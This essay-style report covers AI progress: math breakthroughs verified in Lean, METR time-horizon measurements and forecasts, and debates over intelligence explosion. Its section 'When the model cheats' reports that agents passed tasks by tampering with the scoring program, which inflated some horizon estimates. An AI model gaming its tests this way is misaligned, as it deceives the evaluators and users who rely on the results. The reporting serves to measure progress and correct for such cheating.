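These results count heavily against a prediction that neural networks would stay stuck on unfamiliar puzzles. They don't quite refute Marcus, because a company can make such puzzles familiar to its models by training them on thousands of similar ones. The best time to test generalisation is therefore the day a new kind of test appears. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 when that test launched. Marcus could fairly point to that drop, but he would also have to explain why the best score on ARC-AGI-3 passed 60% after only about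 six months.

### From exam questions to open problems

In mathematics, AI went from failing exams to solving problems that nobody had solved. In July 2025, the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 exceptionally hard problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved. The two sets differ because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If a similar share of the original Tier 4 problems were flawed and all of those were impossible to solve, a perfect solver would still have scored nearly 60%, so the errors would explain only part of the rise.

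Unlike those problems, the Navier–Stokes problem had no known answer. It concerns the equations for moving fluids and is one of seven "Millennium" problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. When the institute announced the prizes in 2000, the mathematician Alain Connes said the problems were "totally inaccessible to computers". OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that one of its models had solved Navier–Stokes in 88 hours, according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*.

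A month later, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706 significant results in the release. Many came with proofs that a computer could check, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors.

The biggest surprise came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann suggested in 1859 that the points where a certain function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If he was right, the number of primes stays as close as possible to the formula that estimates it. Hundreds of papers assume the hypothesis is true. The mathematician Terence Tao had said only 35 days before the announcement that a proof needed "something beyond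 current AI" and might come in 2050, according to Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

### What had mathematicians verified by December?

They had verified that the Riemann proof is correct, though nobody yet fully understood it. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. A small program called the kernel does the checking, using fixed logical rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel is conventional software, not another AI, so it applies the rules literally instead of guessing, and that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, which are unlikely to share a bug.

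Such a check could still mislead in two ways. The code might prove something other than the Riemann hypothesis, or the checker might accept a bad step. To guard against the first, two independent tools were used to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched the standard statement in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, according to International Business Times's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). To guard against the second, the Lean and Mathlib communities ran several checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. They also worked from an inert copy so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 21 November they announced "full confidence" in the result.

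Jennifer Nielsen, who says she is a graduate student in physics, claimed to have found a fatal flaw in the proof, and some AI sceptics spread her claim widely. The experts found that the proof holds, according to Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale* (2026). On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, the shorter of which has 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking that one the next day without finding an error, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT also got favourable results, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

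Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein's guide to its ideas is 265 pages long and still incomplete, and no journal had published a full account of the proof by December. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

The Navier–Stokes results are less well established than the Riemann proof. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI wrote its Navier–Stokes proof in Lean too, but the BBC reported in December that researchers had less confidence in it than in the Riemann proof. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* reports that some accused OpenAI of understating how much it owed to earlier work. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on the same day as the Riemann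 proof, but nobody outside their team had checked it when Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* appeared later that month.

So Connes was wrong about the Riemann hypothesis, and Tao was wrong about what current AI could contribute to a proof. Some mathematicians are unimpressed for other reasons. Maksym Radziwiłł complained that the proof doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. In The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, Eugenia Cheng compared it to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter, which is not mountaineering. These objections are about what mathematics is for, and Cheng's comparison accepts that AI was able to reach the proof.

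### Who had the idea?

Larson could reply that a person supplied the abduction. Alpöge says he saw that two quite different ideas might combine, and steered the work towards a setting where they could. Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics, and suggested a key step that amazed him. The work was a collaboration, so it doesn't show that Claude would have found the approach alone.

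It is also unclear how new the proof's ideas are. Many mathematicians had expected a proof to need a new theory. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that Jonathan Keating of Oxford thinks the proof uses "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker statement, while his colleague James Maynard says it is too early to tell how much is a conceptual breakthrough and how much relies on existing techniques.

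Still, Larson's argument looks much weaker than it did in 2021. Finding a proof takes many guesses about what might be true and what might work, and Claude evidently made good ones. If a system that learned by induction can do this, either abduction is less distinct from induction than he thought, or training produced a method that nobody had to write down. He may still be right that no one has a theory of how abduction works.

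### Reliability without a referee

LeCun presented a second argument in talks in 2023. A language model produces its answer one piece at a time. If each piece has a probability *e* of being wrong, independently of the others, and the model never corrects a mistake, the chance that *n* pieces are all correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, a hundred pieces are all correct 37% of the time, and a thousand about once in 23,000 attempts. Under these assumptions, models should almost always fail at long tasks.

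The arithmetic is correct, but it wrongly assumes that no mistakes get repaired. If the system catches and fixes nine mistakes in ten, the effective error rate falls to 0.1%, and a thousand steps succeed 37% of the time. In the extreme case of the Riemann proof, even one uncaught mistake per million lines would have left 17 million lines with about one chance in 24 million of being flawless. Claude didn't need to get every line right the first time, because Lean rejects a faulty step and the model can try again.

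This suggests that AI will remain unreliable longest in work whose results are hard to test. Mathematicians can check proofs with Lean, and programmers can run a program to see whether it works. There is no comparable test for whether a model's legal advice is unwise or whether it has misunderstood what a customer wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. That would include a lot of AI research, but far from all human work.

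In 2024 Marcus praised AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that paired a neural network with Lean, as the kind of hybrid he had long recommended. Claude with Lean is a similar pairing, so he deserves some credit here. But if hybrids solve the problem, his argument limits only language models working alone and not the industry, because AI companies are already using hybrids.

### Hands, cars and babies

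The critics' case has held up best on physical skill. LeCun's complaint in November that fully self-driving cars don't exist depends on the word "fully", since Waymo's taxis carry passengers without a driver in several American cities, though only in areas the company has chosen. His comparison with teenage learners is harder to answer, because a car that drives well after millions of miles has still needed far more practice than a 17-year-old.

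The same gap exists in language, the strongest subject for LeCun's opponents. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* that babies learn language much faster and more efficiently than language models do. A company can make up for slow learning where data are plentiful, such as text, or where a computer can generate practice problems, as in mathematics. But experience of physical tasks, such as folding laundry in strangers' houses, is expensive to collect. Nobody has shown that this obstacle is permanent, and a system that learned even a few times more efficiently might get past it.

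### Why isn't a high score enough?

Understanding AI points out that abilities that tend to go together in people may not go together in machines. A person who can prove a famous theorem can almost certainly also plan a wedding, but we could end up with AI that solves the hardest problems in mathematics and struggles to plan the wedding. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, even Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who expects AGI within a couple of years, thinks it will be "jagged", meaning much better at some tasks than at others.

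Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, use an older definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. A benchmark samples only a few of those environments, and they are right that a high score doesn't show that a system can achieve goals in the others. The ARC Prize Foundation agrees about its own test and says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI.

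They also call today's systems "statistical approximations" of intelligence, which is harder to assess. Marcus (2023), in *Math is hard*, complained that language models don't "truly understand" multiplication, however much data they learn from. He had a good test at the time, since the models often got long multiplications wrong. But a model that can use a calculator gets them right, and if it still doesn't truly understand multiplication, no test score will ever show that. Such a claim may be true, but we can't use it to predict what the machine will fail to do next year.

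Critics also have to judge successes and failures by the same standard, because if they count only the failures, they can never find out that they are wrong. If a model's failure on the Tower of Hanoi is evidence that it can't generalise, then a later model's success at games it has never seen is evidence that the later model can. Neither result is conclusive.

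## How fast is AI progressing, and can the pace last?

On software tasks with checkable answers, the best AI systems can now do work that takes a skilled person about a week, and the length of the tasks they can do has been doubling roughly every four months. Progress on ordinary work is harder to measure and looks less impressive. Spending on AI can't keep growing at its present rate for many more years, so progress will probably slow unless AI makes research much more productive.

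Much of the debate is about one graph, METR's plot of time horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites Google DeepMind engineer Zhengdong Wang, who wrote in 2025 that many people first encounter the argument for AI's importance through this benchmark.

### How METR builds a time horizon

METR's January 2026 suite had 228 automatically scorable tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR paid skilled professionals to do the work and took the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needed an hour and another needed four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task six times.

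METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* next fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. One way to write it is 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where t is the length of the task and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50% whatever b is, so h is the time horizon.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that task length predicts success fairly well because agents tend to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with any single step. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works, and agents usually finish several times faster. Solving a thousand one-hour problems does not give a model a long horizon, because METR counts that as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

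| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The first five values come from METR (2026), which published them before correcting a statistical mistake in March. The last comes from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The figure of a working week comes second-hand from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which attributes it to The Information. It also rests on a new set of longer tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. But Benjamin Todd, founder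 of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reached a similar figure of 30–40 hours using Anthropic's internal index of its models' capabilities.

### Which doubling time?

In January, METR calculated doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. According to Faisal, the November update gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. Small differences in doubling time compound over the years. The table below starts from one working week in September 2026 and assumes fifty working weeks in a year.

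| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon in September 2027 | Horizon in September 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17-fold | 17 weeks | 6 years |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 10 weeks | 2 years |
| 196 days | 3.6-fold | 3.6 weeks | 13 weeks |

The 89-day figure is uncertain because it depends partly on the choice of tasks. On METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. When METR changed the tasks, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 35% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR considers the new tasks an improvement but acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to this choice.

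Multiplying task length by the same amount doesn't always add the same difficulty, either. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons without assuming that it does. He found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking thirty. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

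Fithian's correction makes the recent acceleration look, if anything, more impressive, even though some of the growth since GPT-4 was easy. On METR's January figures, the horizon doubled about every 174 days between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a period that includes the easy growth, and about every 113 days from there to Opus 4.5, so progress sped up as the steps got harder.

### A steady line and an exponential curve

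Epoch AI, the group behind FrontierMath, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model on one scale, so that it can compare models that took different tests. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the rise has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

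A steady rise in ECI points can describe the same progress as exponential growth in the time horizon, just as each extra point of earthquake magnitude means ten times as much shaking. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. At fifteen points a year, the time horizon would double every four months and grow eightfold in a year.

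Neither scale shows how fast intelligence itself is growing. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that a degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat, while no measure of AI has units like that. The claim that AI "is improving exponentially" is therefore about a particular measure. A forecast that an AI will complete a certain kind of month-long project avoids the problem, because outsiders can check it without agreeing on a unit.

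Lewis's point also complicates claims that progress is accelerating, since a scale might be stretched at the top. The largest reported acceleration is at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, METR found that the company's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Naam thinks much of this was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that a single jump at Mythos, with no faster pace otherwise, could explain the models Anthropic has released, but argues that its unreleased models rule this out.

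Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). OpenAI's 16.4 points a year is only 17% above Epoch's 14, and the two figures cover different periods. So the evidence of an acceleration is decent for one company but much weaker for the industry as a whole.

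### Is half the time good enough?

A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. If b is 1 in the formula above, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 30 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of up to 73 seconds. Real curves have roughly this shape. Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours at 50% success, but about 4 hours at 80%.

This is a good objection to the claim that a one-week horizon means an AI can replace an employee for a week. It is a weaker objection to the trend, because METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates. A fourfold gap is two doublings, so at the November pace the 80% horizon would reach any given length about seven months after the 50% horizon. If the curve kept its shape up to 99% reliability, the 99% horizon would be about two years behind. METR hasn't measured the 99% horizon, because doing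 so would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks would easily distort the result.

The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks that a model does reliably and tasks it can't do. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who learned which tasks it does reliably could get a success rate well above 50% by giving it only those.

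### Too few long tasks

METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite, and it estimated the others. This leaves wide margins of error in its time-horizon estimates, such as the 95% interval for Opus 4.5, which ran from under three hours to over twelve.

The measurement problem gets worse as models improve. To find the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and by the spring of 2026 it was running out of them. If a model succeeds at nearly everything, that length lies beyond the longest tasks in the suite, and one or two results can change the estimate greatly. METR therefore warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with that suite. The November suite includes much longer tasks, but their lengths are again partly estimates.

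A shortage of hard tasks makes METR's recent values uncertain in both directions. It could hide an acceleration as easily as a slowdown, so it is not a reason to think progress is slower than METR reports.

### When the model cheats

An agent can pass a test without doing the work, for instance by tampering with the program that scores it. METR searches for such runs with keywords and language models, then has several people review the flagged runs. The measured time horizon is longer if these runs count as successes than if they count as failures.

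Correcting for cheating used to make little difference. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which is more than four and a half doublings, or about sixteen months of progress at the November rate. The low figure is the better guide to what a user can rely on, but it may understate ability, since an agent that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task without cheating.

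### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite right answer, unlike most jobs. The people it times are also new to the project, so they work more slowly than someone who already knows it. Naam estimates that an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times faster than a generally skilled programmer. If every task took a tenth of the time METR measured, every horizon would also be a tenth as long, but the doubling time would stay the same, so AI would reach each milestone about a year later.

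Work that needs judgement is a more serious problem, because developers can't easily reward good answers when nobody can quickly check them. METR tested such work in its November update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised.

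There is now evidence from real jobs too. The November update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. The estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Naam used OpenAI's data to estimate the length of task that agents complete successfully 80% of the time. He got about 16 minutes, after adjusting upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Similar data from Google gave about 9 minutes. Converting ECI scores into METR's horizons gives estimates 33 and 41 times longer. This is strong evidence that benchmark horizons don't reliably measure the length of job an AI company can safely hand to an agent.

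However, the size of Naam's gap depends heavily on the 80% bar. OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so raising the bar from about 50% to 80% cuts the task length they can handle to roughly a tenth, compared with a quarter for Mythos on METR's tasks. In real work, success appears to depend less on length and more on the kind of task. The same agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

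Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. Whether the gap is widening matters more than its current size, because a constant 33-fold gap (about five doublings) would delay each milestone by eighteen months, whereas a widening gap could delay it indefinitely.

OpenAI's other figures, however, suggest rapid progress. In October its agents succeeded at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, while in March they had succeeded at 23% of tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete at a given success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months. A logistic curve fitted to the four percentages gives about two doublings, which is close to METR's pace. This calculation is rough because it uses very few numbers, and researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the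 models improved. But it suggests that agents are quickly getting better at long tasks while still failing too many short ones.

### Can the inputs keep growing?

METR's data can't show whether AI progress is near a ceiling, because, as METR points out, tiny changes lead to very different ceilings when an S-curve is fitted to the data. Better evidence comes from what companies put into AI development.

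Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% on the previous year, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. If that growth rate continued, they would spend about $7 trillion in 2030, or more than a fifth of current annual US GDP. That growth won't last until 2030 unless AI starts to generate extraordinary revenue.

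The cost of using AI in research is rising even faster. At OpenAI's list prices, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up 62% from September. If that monthly growth continued for another year, the cost would reach nearly $800,000 a day per researcher. OpenAI itself pays less than list price, but even a steep discount would not make that affordable.

Computing power would keep growing even if spending grew more slowly. If the amount of computation a dollar buys keeps doubling every sixteen months, as Kurzweil calculates, a fixed budget will buy about 68% more each year. Companies might run short of chips and electricity before they run short of money, because chip factories, power stations and transmission lines take years to build. According to Epoch's ranking, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 drew about 946 megawatts. One ten times larger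 would need nearly as much electricity as New York City uses on a hot summer day.

It is unclear how much of the recent progress came from spending. METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Both could be right, since companies also spend money on staff and experiments. If Imas and Garicano are right, the acceleration is more likely to fade when budgets stop growing so fast.

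### The case for a slowdown from 2027

Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum thread on his essays about AI and compute. One of his main arguments is that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, is very inefficient, because the model may produce a long solution and get feedback only on whether it was right. Longer tasks require more computation for each piece of feedback.

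*METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January figures, explains why this would cause a slowdown at a particular time. Companies used to spend very little of their computing power on reinforcement learning, so they could increase that share much faster than the total. Suppose, as an invented example, that reinforcement learning takes 1% of a company's computing power and that the total quadruples every year. The company could multiply its reinforcement learning by forty each year for two years, but by then it would be using all its computing power, and after that it could only quadruple reinforcement learning each year. According to the post, horizons have been growing about tenfold a year and should return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizeable share of computing power.

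That slowdown was not visible by November 2026. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the earlier of the post's two dates looks wrong, though the slowdown Ord describes does not begin until 2027. Some people also expect AI's growing contribution to research to make up for scarcer computing power. METR reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic that would prevent further progress, but Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks, so that expectation is hard to assess.

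The argument about reinforcement learning seems sound, because no part of a budget can grow faster than the whole for ever, but it implies a slowdown, not a halt. Even if the doubling time returned to 196 days immediately, the horizon would reach about thirteen working weeks by September 2028.

### What the trend supports as a forecast

A reasonable forecast is that the 50% horizon on checkable software tasks will reach between four and seventeen working weeks within the next year, with about ten as the best single guess. Two years ahead, the same doubling times give anything from three months to six years. The trend alone doesn't give a date for AGI, because that requires deciding how long a horizon AGI would need and whether skill at checkable tasks will carry over to work that requires judgement. METR finds similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points.

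Even fast exponential growth is not a singularity, because it never becomes infinite at a definite date, as a hyperbola does. When METR compared possible curves for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola. The doubling time has shortened since then, which would happen on a hyperbola, but would also happen if companies spent heavily on a new training method for a couple of years. On a hyperbola, the doubling time would have to keep shrinking, but METR's figure was 89 days in January 2026 and about 110 in November, although the two readings used different tasks and so are only roughly comparable.

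## Would machines that improve themselves set off runaway growth?

Self-improving machines would set off runaway growth if each improvement made the next one come sooner, but nobody yet knows whether that would happen. AI systems' research ability would have to improve faster than new discoveries became harder to make. Published estimates lean slightly towards yes, but they use limited data, and researchers still disagree about whether a shortage of computing power would hold the process back.

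### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from his ultraintelligent machine. People would have designed that machine, so if it was a better designer than they were, it could design a better machine, and its successors could do the same. But he didn't say how large each improvement would be or how long it would take, and an explosion depends on both.

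In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned this into a series of premises, so that critics would have to say which one they reject. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of that, and AI++ within decades more, unless a "defeater" stops people or machines from using an ability they have. Examples of defeaters are a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban.

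Chalmers gives two main reasons to expect AI at all. The brain is a machine whose parts obey physical laws, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do the same faster. Neither reason supports a particular date, and he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

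If people build AI with a method that is easy to improve, they can soon push it past the human level, to AI+. Chalmers thinks machine learning is probably such a method. Copying a brain is not, because a more accurate copy is no cleverer than the original.

The last step, the explosion itself, requires what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. If instead a 10% gain led to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the machines would keep improving for ever but never become more than about 21% more intelligent than they were at the start.

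Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious objection to the mechanism. He replies that small differences in ability can make large differences to what people design, since Alan Turing helped invent the computer and an average person would not have. This example is suggestive, but it doesn't show whether Turing's successors found the next invention easier. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his article and said he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

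Chalmers also allows that machines might become far better at programming without getting much better at science, diplomacy or anything else people care about. He suspects that enough abilities would improve together to make an intelligence explosion interesting, but calls this an open question. He thinks the most likely obstacle is that people, or the machines themselves, will decide not to continue. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 were a small and temporary example.

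### Can a clever machine make a cleverer one?

The simplest argument for runaway growth relies on speed alone. Yudkowsky reasoned in a 1996 essay that if computing speed doubles with every two years of research, machines doing the research would need two years for the first doubling, one year for the second and six months for the third. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. The essay predicted a singularity by 2021, but Chalmers points out that Yudkowsky later marked it "obsolete".

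In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh objects that a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess, a comparison he borrows from Vinge. He expected machines to surpass us within 30 or 40 years, but thought people might have to program much of the improvement painfully themselves. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) answers this by suggesting that a machine might also develop better ways of representing problems, which would make it cleverer as well as faster. Speed also matters more once a mind is capable of research, since a good mathematician with a thousand years to think would probably produce a lot.

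Walsh's better argument is that doing a task well is different from being able to improve your own intelligence. A program that learns to recognise speech gets better at recognising speech, not at inventing learning algorithms. In 2016, he could say that people had made every improvement to deep learning themselves. People also find it much easier to learn a skill than to get better at learning in general, and IQ scores have risen only slowly over the past century.

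A program can improve itself and then stop improving. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang gave the example of a compiler in his 2021 *New Yorker* essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions a computer can run, and a good one produces instructions that run faster. If you use a good compiler to compile its own code, you get a faster compiler, but doing it again gives you the same compiler because the first round already applied every optimization it has.

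Unlike a compiler, some AI systems can now devise new techniques. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites cases in which AI found better algorithms for training neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, which is most of the computation in running them. Walsh's distinction has become less useful because improving AI is now one of the tasks developers train their systems to do. Chiang's example is still a good warning that a few successful rounds of self-improvement don't guarantee more.

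Walsh also asks why human intelligence should be a tipping point, when it is only one stretch of a spectrum that starts below the cockroach and nothing in nature marks it out. Human-level intelligence still matters in practice because people do the AI research that machines can't, and training a researcher takes more than twenty years. Once a machine can do the job, a company can run as many copies as its computers will support. Walsh grants that some level of intelligence might be a tipping point. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had published similar objections a year before Walsh, but in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) he still leans towards thinking that a singularity will happen.

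### Brains, tools and civilisation

François Chollet, the designer of the ARC-AGI tests, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that intelligence can't grow on its own, because it depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture. A brilliant person born 10,000 years ago had few words and no books, which limited what they could achieve. People with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world today. Inventions come from civilisation as a whole, with its libraries, computers and institutions, so he argues that no single machine will be able to build its own successor, just as no single person could. Chiang makes much the same point about technological progress.

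Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He repeatedly asks why Chollet's reasoning wouldn't also show that people can't be much cleverer than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too, and even the cleverest never built a rocket, but that was no evidence that humans couldn't reach the Moon. We can't infer what a different kind of mind could do from the range of ability within one species.

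Chollet also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems, including those in worlds where the past is no guide to the future. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so after four heads in a row it predicts another with probability 5/6. The rule is useless on a fair coin, but with any other coin its predictions soon approach the true bias. That makes it more general than a rule that always predicts heads with probability 0.73. A person is more general still, because they can also notice that the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails. Generality therefore comes in degrees, at least in a world with patterns, and the theorem doesn't rule out a machine more general than we are.

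Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo Zero as evidence that one machine can outdo the accumulated work of many people. After three days of playing the board game Go against itself, this DeepMind program surpassed what human players had learned over centuries. That is a good counterexample to Chollet's general claim, but ideas are harder to test in AI research than in Go. A Go program can play millions of games, each with a clear winner, whereas an AI researcher may have to train a large model to find out whether an idea works.

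Yudkowsky also cites a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. He infers that people combine their brainpower very inefficiently, so a machine wouldn't need the computing power of a thousand brains to match a thousand people. Copies of an AI could share what they learn much more easily than people can, but they might still waste a lot of time pursuing the same ideas.

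Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether progress accelerates. Chollet's earlier essay, *The Singularity is not coming*, argued that science advances at a steady pace even though the number of scientists grows exponentially. Yudkowsky broadly accepts this for recent decades and blames human institutions. But he rejects Chollet's further claim that feedback loops never produce exponential growth in practice, because world GDP has grown exponentially. They are partly measuring different things. If engineers made ten discoveries a decade and each made some machine 10% better, the number of discoveries would grow steadily while the machine improved exponentially. Still, the need for ever more scientists to maintain that pace is the most important part of Chollet's case, and it doesn't depend on his view of intelligence.

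### When ideas get harder to find

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves named this problem the "complexity brake" in 2011. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen applied this to AI by arguing that human-level AI would need software as well as hardware, and that to get the software people would have to understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. He didn't expect this by 2045.

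In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) replied to Allen that the genome contains too little information to specify a separate design for every part of the brain, so much of the brain's complexity must come from repeating simpler patterns. This dispute matters less now because developers built today's AI from scratch, without a detailed understanding of the brain. The complexity brake on neuroscience therefore did little to stop them, but AI research may have a brake of its own.

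In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) thinks that new ideas get harder to find as research advances, much as a pond gets harder to fish once the easy fish are caught. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going between 1971 and 2014 through enormous increases in labour and capital, while the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold.

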